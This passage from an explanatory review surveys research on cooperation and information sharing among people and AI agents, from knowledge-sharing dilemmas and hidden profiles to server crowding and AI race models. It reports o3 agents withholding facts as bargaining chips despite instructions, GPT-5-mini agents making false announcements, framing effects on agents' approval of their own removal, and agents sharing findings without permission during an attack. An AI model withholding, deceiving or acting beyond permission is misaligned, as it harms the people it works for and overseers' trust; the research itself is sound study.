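One objection to nearly all this evidence is that how agents manage lakes and reserves described in a prompt is weak evidence of how they behave at work. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, add that models may have learned from their training data how to cooperate in standard games, so good results could reflect recall instead of reasoning. Their simulation gives agents no payoff table, so the agents must learn the effects of fishing and punishing from experience.

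If recall is the problem, agents should do worse in unfamiliar situations than these experiments suggest. But the games could also exaggerate failure, because the agents with the energy reserve had no one to ask and no way to talk, while a company that runs real agents can set limits, watch the logs and step in.

Agents' sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem. Rehm found that a single sentence of framing could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent. In the collective-risk game, stating the goal plainly reduced Claude's average contribution at zero risk from about 18 units to 0.3. Because these effects are so large, the failure rate in a game can't be used to predict the failure rate of deployed agents, whose instructions will differ.

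Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable. When the energy reserve refilled more slowly and nothing else changed, models from three companies began to overdraw it at the same point. This is good evidence that scarcity triggers overuse under those instructions, though not that it would under others. Operators of shared computing systems could test this on real work. They already record who uses what, and they could vary the limits or instructions for randomly chosen groups of agents, much as Slough and colleagues did with monitoring.

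## Whether people and AI agents share what they know

Members of a group often don't share useful knowledge, either because sharing has a downside for the giver or because nobody realises who needs what. Yet knowledge ought to be easier to share than fish or electricity, because someone who passes on a fact still has it. This makes shared knowledge a public good rather than a common-pool resource.

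### What the giver loses

Cabrera and Cabrera (2002), in *Knowledge-Sharing Dilemmas*, describe an employee who has found a better way of working. A short document would help her colleagues, but writing it takes time that she could spend on work with a clearer return, such as sales that earn her a commission. If she competes with those colleagues, sharing the method also gives away her advantage. But it may earn her praise or a reputation as an expert, and if she values these enough, the dilemma disappears.

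Connolly, Thorn and Heminger (2015), in *Discretionary databases as social dilemmas*, a chapter first published in 1992, apply the same reasoning to databases that people fill voluntarily. Suppose ten salespeople each know one fact. Each fact is worth 2 points to each of the other nine, and the effort of writing it down is equivalent to losing 5 points. If everyone contributes, each gains 18 points and loses 5. But a salesperson gains nothing from her own entry, because she already knew the fact, so she is 5 points better off leaving it out whatever the others do. The incentive to withhold is stronger than in Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, where contributors get back 0.4 of each token. If writing took no effort, she would lose nothing by contributing, but she would still have no private reason to do so.

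*A Motivational Model for Resolving Social Dilemmas in Discretionary Databases* (Kalman, Fulk and Monge, 2000) describes experiments in which Connolly and Thorn tested two remedies, both of which raised contributions to a shared database. Under one, people who retrieved a fact paid the person who had entered it. Under the other, the whole group received a small bonus that depended on how well its members did in a later task using the database.

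The incentive view predicts the first result. With ten salespeople, a price of 1 per reader would earn an author 9 for an effort of 5. But anyone who values the fact at less than 1 would go without it, even though another copy costs nothing.

The success of the group bonus is harder to explain by private incentives, because the bonus was small and even members who contributed nothing received it. Connolly and colleagues attributed its effect to people identifying with their group.

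Kalman and colleagues propose a formula for when such identification is enough:

motivation = identification × belief that the database helps the organisation × belief that the group can fill it × belief that one's own entry matters

Because the formula multiplies its terms, the result is zero if any term is zero. An employee devoted to her company will still write nothing if she thinks nobody will use her entry. The formula is a proposal rather than a finding, but it shows how doubts about others could keep a database empty even when people want to help.

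In later experiments, which Cress and Kimmerle summarise in *Limitations of Participation*, people first earned money by doing calculations. Entering the results in a database took time, which reduced their earnings. In a second phase, everyone earned more if the database held more results. People contributed 32 percent of their results in groups of 6 and 38 percent in groups of 50, a difference that was not statistically significant. People gained nothing from their own entries in groups of either size, so this result does not refute Olson.

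Paying people when others used their entries had the expected effect, but it was smaller than the payoffs implied. Recommending a number of contributions and telling people how much the rest of the group was giving also affected what they gave, although neither changed what a contribution cost. People sometimes accept a personal risk to share. *The Social Dilemma of Big Data* reports an online experiment in which US citizens were willing to donate personal data for public benefit even though it might leak.

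### Letting others experiment

Somebody has to produce knowledge before anyone can share it. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) analyses groups whose members can each try an uncertain option and see the results when others try it.

In a simplified example, two farmers each earn 5 a year from a familiar crop. A new crop has a 30 percent chance of suiting the region. It would earn each farmer 10 a year if it does and nothing if it doesn't. One season on one farm is enough to show both farmers whether it does. A farmer who tries the new crop expects to earn 3 that year instead of 5, so the trial costs him 2.

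- **One season remains after the trial.** The knowledge is worth 0.3 × 5, or 1.5, to each farmer. Neither will pay 2 for it, although it is worth 3 to the two of them together.
- **Two seasons remain.** The knowledge is worth 3 to each farmer, so either would run the trial if he were alone. But each does better if his neighbour runs it, as in the game of chicken, and both may put it off.

Secrecy would remove the reason to wait, but then each farmer would have to repeat the same trial. Bolton and Harris also found that when one trial is inconclusive, a member may experiment more, because good early results encourage others to run trials too, which produces more evidence. This reduces free riding but doesn't eliminate it.

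### Facts that never come up

People can also fail to share when they have the same aim and sharing takes almost no effort. Suppose a committee of three must choose between two candidates, Adams and Baker. Everyone knows Baker's four strengths. Adams has six, but each member knows only two of them, and no two members know the same ones. Each member therefore prefers Baker by 4 to 2, although Adams is ahead by 6 to 4. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

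In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of students choose among candidates for student body president. Most groups chose the best candidate when every member had read all the facts, but most chose someone else when the facts in his favour were scattered among the members, even though they could have pooled all the facts by talking.

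This can happen even if no one deliberately withholds information. Suppose each committee member has a 40 percent chance of mentioning any fact he knows. All three members know each of Baker's strengths, so each strength has a 78 percent chance of coming up. Each of Adams's strengths is known to only one member and has a 40 percent chance. After the discussion, a member knows 3.6 of Adams's strengths on average and still prefers Baker. The imbalance is worse in larger groups. With six members, a fact that everyone knows has a 95 percent chance of coming up, while a fact that only one member knows still has a 40 percent chance.

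Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) combined the results of such experiments in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups mentioned far more of the facts that everyone knew than of those that only one member knew. These groups also found the best option much less often than groups whose members all had full information. Groups that mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew made better decisions.

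Discussing a fact helps a group only if members take it in. In *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) treat discussing information and processing it as separate steps, each of which can be too superficial or too one-sided. For instance, members may stick to the choice they made before the meeting. *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect* combines nine studies of this tendency.

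These failures need different remedies from an empty database. A bonus for contributing does little to make a committee member share a fact if he doesn't realise that only he knows it. He lacks what Kimmerle and Cress (2008), in *Knowledge Communication with Shared Databases*, call metaknowledge, which includes knowing what others know and what they need. Dennis Stewart and Stasser (1995) found that groups discussed more of the scattered facts when members were told who was the expert on what. In hidden-profile experiments, a member may also keep quiet to avoid annoying the majority, but such unwillingness can't be the main explanation, since the example produces the same pattern when members mention facts at random.

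### Ten agents and a hundred facts

Researchers can separate these causes more cleanly with AI agents, because software can take over part of an agent's job. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model 100 facts, such as a department's budget, with each copy starting with a different set. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular facts and earns $10,000 when the agent submits it. A public directory lists who holds each fact. Messages are free, agents can take any number of actions per turn, and an agent that sends a fact keeps its own copy. The researchers instructed every agent to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

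An agent can ask for facts in one round and submit the finished tasks in the next, so ten agents can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that requests everything it needs, sends everything others request, and submits finished tasks immediately averaged 204 tasks, which serves as the ceiling.

Yadav and colleagues then ran two more versions. In one, software requested every missing fact from every agent that held it, so the model only had to reply and submit. In the other, software answered all requests truthfully, so the model only had to ask and submit.

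| Model | Share of ceiling | With automatic requests | With automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 reached 95 percent of the ceiling when software replied to the agents' requests, so it could do the work. Having software make the requests instead did not help, which suggests that the agents weren't giving each other the facts they asked for. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at asking for what it needed, and GPT-4.1-mini did badly at both.

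The agents also wrote private notes before acting. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding facts, using them as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39 percent of o3's notes, 8 percent of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a fact "a great bargaining chip". o3's notes are consistent with its behaviour, although a model's notes don't always reveal what determined its choice.

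The evidence suggests that o3-mini was willing to share. Yadav and colleagues count it among the models that fail to cooperate because its result fell from 50 to 17 percent when software made the requests, but it had shared well enough to reach 50 percent before. It answered 95 percent of requests in the normal version, and only 0.1 percent of its notes contained the suspicious phrases. The software sends requests to every holder, so the agents have more messages to deal with, and o3-mini may have lost track.

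In both versions of the test, the model also has to submit the tasks itself. With automatic requests, o3 submitted only 43 percent of the tasks for which it had all the facts, but with automatic replies it submitted all of them. Some of its loss therefore came from not submitting tasks that were ready while it dealt with other agents, so the 15 percent figure overstates how much it withheld.

### Why withhold something that is free to give

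In this experiment, sending a fact never lowers the sender's own revenue, so it is not a social dilemma in the usual sense. An agent that maximized only its own revenue would be indifferent between sharing and withholding facts, so all agents sharing and all agents withholding would both be equilibria. But an agent that followed its instructions would always share.

Bargaining could still make sense for a selfish agent if its partners also withheld facts, since it might trade its facts for theirs. The notes suggest that o3 saw the situation this way, although the prompt didn't mention trading. The model may have applied a habit from other situations, like the models that kept paying to prevent a disaster when there was no risk of one.

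Three changes to the experiment tested how easily such behaviour shifts. The first added a short protocol telling agents to request all the facts they needed, send what others requested and submit finished tasks at once. The second paid the sender 1,000 dollars for each fact it shared, a tenth of what a task earned. The third hid public system messages, the other agents' revenue and the agent's own earlier notes from each agent.

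| Model | Normal | Protocol | Sharing bonus | Less visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 37% | 33% | 32% |
| o3 | 17% | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 10% | 7% | 12% |

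The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, which supports the view that o3 had been withholding facts. Yadav and colleagues conclude more generally that protocols help models that lack competence and bonuses help models that don't cooperate. GPT-5-mini doesn't fit this pattern. It performed almost perfectly when software answered its requests, so it was competent, yet the protocol helped it more than the bonus did. The protocol also told agents to send facts when asked, so it could have corrected either problem. It may have worked by clarifying what "cooperate" meant.

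Doubling the number of agents to twenty roughly doubled the maximum number of tasks they could complete, to 400. Twenty Gemini 2.5 Pro agents completed 293 tasks, but twenty DeepSeek-R1 agents completed only 82, slightly fewer than a group of ten had completed in a comparison run.

Yadav and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its score, but with only eight models they could have missed a fairly strong one. All eight models came out in 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how much today's models withhold. The method should stay useful for longer, since anyone can test a newer model by automating one half of an exchange.

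More sharing among AI agents isn't always good for people. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents had shared findings on a large scale without permission during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### Facts that arrive garbled

Agents that willingly share facts may still misunderstand each other. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on small mazes. The researchers made two copies of each maze map and hid a different half of the squares on each. A model either solved the maze alone with both maps or worked with a second instance of itself, with each agent seeing only one map. The two agents could talk however they liked but had to agree on every move.

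Nearly all the models did worse in pairs than alone, including some that solved almost every maze by themselves. A single agent with both half-maps had the same information as a pair, so the loss came from having to exchange it. Davidson and colleagues call this the collaboration gap. It was especially large for small models trained to imitate larger ones.

In one conversation, two copies of Grok 3 failed to coordinate partly because they read coordinates differently. The first agent gave the row first, so (1, 2) meant the square to the right of the start. The second gave the column first, so (1, 2) meant the square below the start, which its map showed as a wall. When the second agent reported a wall at (1, 2), the first apologised for having suggested a move to the right. The first agent had also wrongly reported the square below as clear, and the two agreed to move down, into the wall.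 The start and goal were at (1, 1) and (5, 5), which are the same in either order, so nothing alerted the agents to the misunderstanding.

An agreed way of naming squares might have helped these agents. A bonus for sharing would not have, since both readily described their maps. Davidson and colleagues also found that much of the gap closed when a stronger model handled the first few turns before a weaker one took over, presumably because the weaker model could continue with conventions that already worked.

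### Recommendations and probabilities

Agents can't always pass on everything they know, for example when the material is too long for another agent to read. They could exchange only their recommendations, but these leave out how sure each agent is. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows that this omission can stop a group from combining its information.

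One of their examples amounts to the following conversation about whether to approve a repair.

1. The first agent's evidence suggests a 70 percent chance that the repair will work.
2. The second agent has a fact that either raises this to 85 percent or lowers it to 55 percent. Today it lowers it to 55.
3. The first agent has one more fact, whose meaning depends on the second agent's. Given what the second agent knows, it lowers the chance to 45 percent, so they should reject the repair.

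If the agents exchange probabilities, they reach 45 percent and reject the repair. If they only say yes or no, the second agent says yes whether its probability is 85 or 55 percent, so the first learns nothing from the answer and can't tell what its remaining fact means. The first agent says yes again, and they approve the repair. In this example, exchanging recommendations leads to the wrong decision one time in four, however long the agents talk. A committee that begins by taking a vote may lose information in the same way.

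However, the probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that when an agent says 70 percent, it is right 70 percent of the time. When Shi and colleagues had language models solve mazes together, the models' stated probabilities were often no more useful than plain recommendations. Correcting these probabilities using the models' past accuracy consistently improved results. An honest but overconfident agent can thus mislead its partners almost as much as one that withholds what it knows.

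### False announcements

Agents may also say things that turn out to be untrue. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which 20 copies of GPT-5-mini build industry and weapons. Their activity depletes a shared environment, and everyone loses if it runs out. Agents can attack their neighbours to seize industry, and in most runs they announce whom, if anyone, they will attack next. The researchers misled the agents by telling them that they could restore the environment.

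When agents had not been given permission to lie, 44 percent of their announcements did not match what they did next, compared with 65 percent when they had explicit permission. Most of the agents whose announcements did not match their actions had announced an attack and then either held back or attacked someone else. At most 2 percent of announcements promised peace and were followed by an attack.

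Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch as a lie, which probably overstates deception. An agent announces its plan a turn in advance, and by the time it acts its neighbours may have more weapons or less industry. An agent that sincerely announced an attack could sensibly call it off because the neighbour has just armed itself. The rise from 44 to 65 percent is better evidence of deliberate deception, because both conditions used the same game and only the permission differed.

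Unreliable announcements still changed how the groups fared. The environment collapsed in 40 percent of runs without announcements and in 7 percent of runs with them. But with announcements, the average share of agents that survived fell from 65 to 35 percent, and attacks became slightly more frequent. When agents could see how truthful their neighbours had been, the overall rate of false announcements stayed largely the same, yet more of the environment survived. The agents may have learned whose announcements to ignore, which would protect the group without making anyone more honest.

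## When information known to everyone makes a group do worse

A group can do worse after all its members learn the same true fact, even if nobody lies or withholds anything. Learning what others had earned, for example, made players in public goods games less cooperative. In most of the cases below, shared information pushes everyone toward the same choice when the group needs its members to make different ones.

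### A bar with room for sixty

In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur described the El Farol problem, an anti-coordination game named after a bar in Santa Fe. Each week 100 people decide separately whether to go to the bar, which is pleasant only if it isn't too crowded. Suppose going is worth 1 to each visitor if at most 60 people go and −1 if more do, while staying home is worth 0.

If everyone believes a forecast of 40 visitors, all 100 people go, and if everyone believes a forecast of 80, nobody goes. Either forecast turns out wrong because people act on it, however carefully the forecaster studied past attendance.

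| How people decide | Average attendance | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|
| All believe a forecast of 40 | 100 | −100 |
| All believe a forecast of 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Each goes with a chance of about 60% (equilibrium) | 60 | 0 |
| Each goes with a chance of 50% | 50 | 48 |
| A list names 60 people | 60 | 60 |

In the equilibrium with random choices, going must be worth exactly as much as staying at home, since otherwise people would go more or less often. They therefore gain nothing from the bar on average, although a planner could get 60 out of it. The list is also an equilibrium, because nobody on it gains by staying away and anyone else who came would make the bar too crowded.

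Arthur's simulated visitors each had a different set of rules for predicting attendance and used the one that had recently been most accurate. Average attendance settled near 60 without a list, because visitors with different rules made different predictions from the same record.

### A new road that lengthens every trip

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road can slow everybody down. Suppose 40 drivers make the same trip each morning and choose between two routes. The northern route is a narrow road followed by a wide one, and the southern route is a wide road followed by a narrow one. A wide road always takes 45 minutes, while a narrow road takes one minute for each car that uses it. With 20 drivers on each route, every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

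The city then builds a one-minute link from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. The first driver to use it needs 20 + 1 + 21 = 42 minutes. But the shortcut is best for every driver, because a narrow road and the link together take at most 41 minutes, which is less than a wide road takes. Once all 40 drivers use it, every trip takes 40 + 1 + 40 = 81 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route alone would need 85 minutes.

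The link has turned the journey into a prisoner's dilemma, because taking it is quicker for each driver whatever the others do. Choosing at random would therefore not help selfish drivers. A planner would send only four drivers over the link, for an average trip of 64.8 minutes. A toll worth 22 minutes of travel time would help, because only four drivers would then use the link.

The same thing can happen without any construction. Suppose the link was always there but few drivers knew about it:

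| Drivers who know the link | Trip if one knows it (minutes) | Trip if one doesn't (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 65 |
| 10 | 51 | 70 |
| 20 | 61 | 75 |
| 30 | 71 | 80 |
| 40 | 81 | |

A driver saves time by learning about the link, however many others already know about it. But once more than 24 drivers know, even those drivers take longer than everyone did when nobody knew.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, study this effect because navigation apps now tell drivers about routes they would not have found on their own. In their informational paradox, a group of drivers learns about more roads and its own trips become longer as a result. This can occur even in networks where building a road that everyone knows about would never do harm.

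In one example, drivers can travel a route in two halves, with a choice of two roads for each half, or take a bypass that avoids both halves. A small group uses the better road for the first half, which a large group does not know about. Every trip takes 2.5 units of time. When the large group learns about the better road, some of its members crowd onto it, and the small group moves to the bypass, which much of the large group also uses. Every trip then takes 2.75 units.

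Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the paradox is impossible only in networks made of sections joined end to end, where every route through a section includes a road that no other route uses. Few real networks look like this. Any other network can produce the paradox under some travel times, but the proof does not show how often real roads have such travel times. If travel times rise linearly with traffic, selfish drivers spend at most a third more time in total than they would if a planner chose their routes, and differences in what they know do not raise that limit.

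All this assumes that drivers settle into an equilibrium. In *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox*, Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020) question whether drivers who rely on apps and their own memory would ever reach one.

### Trusting a public estimate too much

Public information can also do harm when people want to choose alike, though for a different reason. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) model agents who each pick a number, much as an investor puts a price on a company. Each agent wants its number to be close to both the truth and the numbers that others pick. One agent's gain from being closer to the others is offset by others' losses, so the group as a whole gains only from being close to the truth.

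Each agent has a private estimate, and everyone sees a public one. The public estimate is the better guide to what others will pick because they have all seen it, so agents give it more weight than its accuracy justifies. Any error in it then shifts the whole group.

Let *a* be the precision of the public estimate and *b* that of a private one, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Let *r*, between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent puts on matching the others. In equilibrium the agents weight the public and private estimates in the ratio *a* to *b*(1 − *r*), so they neglect their private estimates more as *r* rises. Making the public estimate slightly more precise then leaves the group worse off if

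*a* ÷ *b* < (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)

The right-hand side is never more than 1/8, a value it reaches when *r* is 3/4. For that value of *r*, the average squared error is as follows, with the error under private estimates alone set to 1:

| Precision of the public estimate ÷ precision of a private one | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (no public estimate) | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.68 |
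| 4 | 0.22 |

Svensson (2005), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the result favours openness. A small improvement in the public estimate can do harm only if that estimate is less than an eighth as precise as a private one, which he considered very unusual. If the two are equally precise, the group is better off with the public estimate than without it, whatever the value of *r*. Morris, Shin and Tong defended the original result in a reply with the same title, pointing out that if the agents' estimates are correlated, harm is possible even when the public estimate is the more precise one.

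Svensson's objection does not apply to the bar or the roads, where even perfectly accurate shared information can do harm by causing crowding.

### Sixteen agents that swing between servers

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested how language models handle such crowding. Sixteen agents, all copies of one model, have one computing job each. In each of four rounds, an agent sends its job to server A or B, or waits. Server A can finish six jobs per round and server B two. If a server receives more jobs than it can finish, it picks among them at random and rejects the rest. The agents can't talk to each other and are told only to complete their own jobs in time.

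In a control version, both servers worked throughout and all agents saw how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round. Twelve groups of GPT-6 Luna, run without extended reasoning, all did the same thing:

1. All 16 agents chose A, which finished six jobs.
2. The ten rejected agents saw that B had been idle and all chose B, which finished two.
3. The eight that remained all went back to A, which finished six.

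The last two jobs had to wait until the fourth round. Jobs waited 1.25 rounds on average when agents could see the request counts, compared with 0.83 when the researchers hid the counts and most rejected agents tried A again. The average would have been 0.5 if eight jobs had finished in each of the first two rounds.

Hiding information is a poor general remedy, because the counts were useful when something had changed. In the main version, A was down for two rounds and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed A as unavailable. In one comparison, groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 74 percent of their deadlines without the counts and 20 percent with them, because a success at A showed that it was working again. Telling agents in advance that A might recover also helped, reducing the share of deadlines that Luna missed from 61 to 7 percent in one version.

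### Nine agents and a true success record

To see what agents do once they know that A works, the researchers scripted the first three rounds. Nine agents were left for the last round, each with three rejections from B behind it. They knew that once A had recovered it would stay up. Some groups then received a true record that A had served a job in the previous round. If *m* of the nine choose A and the others choose B, the number of jobs finished is

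(the smaller of *m* and 6) + (the smaller of 9 − *m* and 2)

| How the nine agents choose | Jobs finished |
|---|---|
| Somebody assigns seven to A and two to B | 8 |
| Each picks A with the best common probability, 74% | 7.40 on average |
| Each picks A with the selfish equilibrium probability, 81% | 7.29 on average |
| All pick A | 6 |

Selfishness hardly matters here, since selfish agents who choose at random in equilibrium lose only 0.11 jobs compared with agents who all use the best common probability. When all nine pick A, each has a six in nine chance of success, but any one of them could switch to B alone and be certain to succeed. The unanimous choice is therefore not an equilibrium, so it isn't a coordination failure in the strict sense either.

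Yet four of the five models made exactly this choice, or very nearly. The results for 24 groups of each model were as follows:

| Model | Jobs finished without the record | Jobs finished with the record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 |

Sharing the record helped Sol greatly, because without it most Sol agents had stayed away from A. For the other four models, the differences were too small or uncertain to count as an effect under the planned tests. Gemini lost jobs in a different way from the other models, by sending about two-thirds of its requests to B, the smaller server, for reasons that remain unclear. In this setup, the true record mostly left capacity unused rather than making results worse. The clearest harm came in a variant where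 the recovered server could finish only three jobs. There, sharing the record raised the proportion of Luna agents choosing A from 36 to 91 percent, and the average number of finished jobs fell from 4.71 to 3.75.

Not knowing how many others were competing does not seem to explain the agents' choices. When the prompt stated that nine agents were active, Haiku still chose A every time, and Luna's choices shifted in opposite directions depending on the layout of the report.

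### The same numbers, dealt out differently

The most informative test added a number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt without giving it any purpose. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. Both versions used the same 24 numbers equally often, so they differed only in how the prompts were grouped.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
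|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Agents chose each server about as often whether or not group members shared a number. Sol chose A in 160 of 216 decisions when members shared a number and in 158 when they didn't, while Gemini's totals were 142 and 144. But with different numbers, 9 of 24 Sol groups and 13 of 24 Gemini groups finished all eight jobs, compared with none and one when members shared a number.

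Sol seems to have applied a threshold to the number. In a related test, it never chose B when the number was below 0.7 and usually did when the number was higher. If everyone in a group has the same high number, most of them choose B, which can finish only two jobs. If the numbers differ, a few agents choose B and the rest choose A.

Copies of one model are prone to crowding because they respond alike to the same input, like the delivery robots that all read one price forecast. The nine agents could not see each other's choices, so they were not following one another. Ezaki and colleagues used the model's response rates in other groups to predict how many jobs a group would finish, with an average error of about 0.06 jobs. People who read the same traffic report spread out by accident because they differ in habits and patience, but someone has to introduce such differences among copies. *Multi-Agent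 Risks from Advanced AI* notes that developers can easily duplicate a trained model, so there may be a great many copies.

Thinking more about what the others will do does not by itself prevent crowding. Sol and Opus both used a medium level of reasoning and still crowded onto A. In an earlier experiment on choosing a route, the same researchers warned agents that others might follow the same advice. The agents all responded to the warning in a similar way, so the congestion persisted.

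### Randomising, assigning and staggering

Random numbers are the easiest remedy to add, but their effect depends on the model. Haiku agents ignored their numbers until the researchers told those with a number below 0.22 to use B and left the rest free to choose. The average number of jobs finished then rose from 6.00 to 7.33. The same instruction reduced Luna's average from 6.25 to 5.25, because over half of the agents free to choose also used B. When the rule told every agent where to go, Sol and Haiku agents followed it exactly and finished an average of 7.46 jobs. They fell short of eight because how many agents had a number below 0.22 varied from group to group.

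Assigning agents to servers removes this remaining loss. If an operator numbers the nine agents and sends the first seven to A and the last two to B, they finish eight jobs every time. No agent would gain by disobeying, since an agent at A succeeds six times in seven but would succeed only two times in three if it joined the two at B. But someone has to know how many jobs are waiting and how many each server can handle. Ezaki and colleagues suggest using a coordinating AI for this, and propose comparing it with a simple scheduling program that has the same information.

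Staggering spreads demand over time instead of between servers. In the control version with 16 agents, eight could have waited for the second round while six used A and two used B. All 16 jobs would then have finished in two rounds instead of four. Engineers already use a related method when many computers lose contact with a server. They make each computer wait a random time before it tries again.

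Sometimes no remedy is needed. When only six jobs were waiting, or a second round was still to come, sending everyone to A did no harm because A could finish all the jobs in time. An operator who sees agents all choose the same server should therefore check whether that server can finish all their jobs before the deadline.

### Knowing a rival's progress in an AI race

Information can also do harm by showing competitors how close they are. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; journal version 2016) modelled teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety precautions from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus this safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, so a safety level of 0.7 leaves a 30 percent chance of disaster.

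Suppose two teams each have a capability equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. For each team, a disaster and the rival's success are both worth 0.

- **Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** By cutting safety a little, a team becomes slightly more likely to win but also more likely to ruin a victory it would have had anyway. With these numbers the second effect is at least as large, so both choose full safety and the risk is zero.
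- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A weak team knows that it will probably lose unless it cuts corners. In equilibrium a team's safety level is half its capability, and the average risk of disaster is 33 percent.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** A leader far ahead can afford full safety. But if its lead is only 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, because with any more the other team could overtake it and still have some chance of success. The average risk is 42 percent.

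The model does not imply that secrecy between rivals is always safer. A rival's success may be only half as bad as a disaster, and precautions may matter more than skill:

| What teams know | Rival's success as bad as disaster, capabilities from 0 to 2 | Rival's success half as bad, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

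In the last column, teams that know each other's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. Teams that know neither are still the safest, but that is unrealistic for developers who already know about their own systems. Armstrong and colleagues thought it realistic when they wrote, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build such an AI or which approach would work.

Their model also makes the extreme assumption that the slightest lead decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the outcome depend less sharply on who is ahead, and find that this usually makes races less dangerous. In their model, revealing capabilities makes rivals compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but harder if they turn out to be close.

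Neither model includes agreements, which can change the value of information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers AI firms that agree to limit their pace but can see each other's progress only after a delay. A longer delay makes breaking the agreement more attractive, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Slow replies weaken the threat of retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma for the same reason. *The IAEA Solution* examines a different agreement, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous line of work in return. When the prize for coming first is large, this deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

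Some evidence suggests that people react to their position in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices depended on how the race stood rather than on the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. This fits the prediction that a weak team cuts corners on safety. But the treatments varied the level of risk rather than what players could see, so the experiment does not establish whether hiding each side's progress would have led players to choose safe development more often.

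## What happens when people delegate to AI agents, and what repairs it

People who share a budget or a calendar can each use their own agent, or they can all give their requests to a single agent, called a coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues compared teams of separate agents with a coordinator in 77 scenarios, including the computing cluster that Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa share. Some of the teams could exchange messages, and the others were silent.

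| Environment | What the users share | Agents in a team | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cluster | Tokens for one night | 4 to 16 | 25 |
| Merge queue | Machines that must test every program change before a release | 4 | 3 |
| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | 17 to 52 | 24 |
| Personal assistants | A group meal order or booking | 4 to 16 | 25 |

Paliskara and colleagues plan to release all of these except the merge queue as a benchmark called MAMUBench. They tested up to five models in each environment, normally with 20 runs per scenario and arrangement.

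### Who cuts the jobs

On the computing cluster, the groups reached the following average shares of the planner benchmark:

| Model | Silent team | Team with messages | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7% | 30% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 12% | 32% |

Messages helped a lot, but the teams still achieved less than half as much as a coordinator. The coordinators also fell well short of the best plan, even though they could see everyone's requests.

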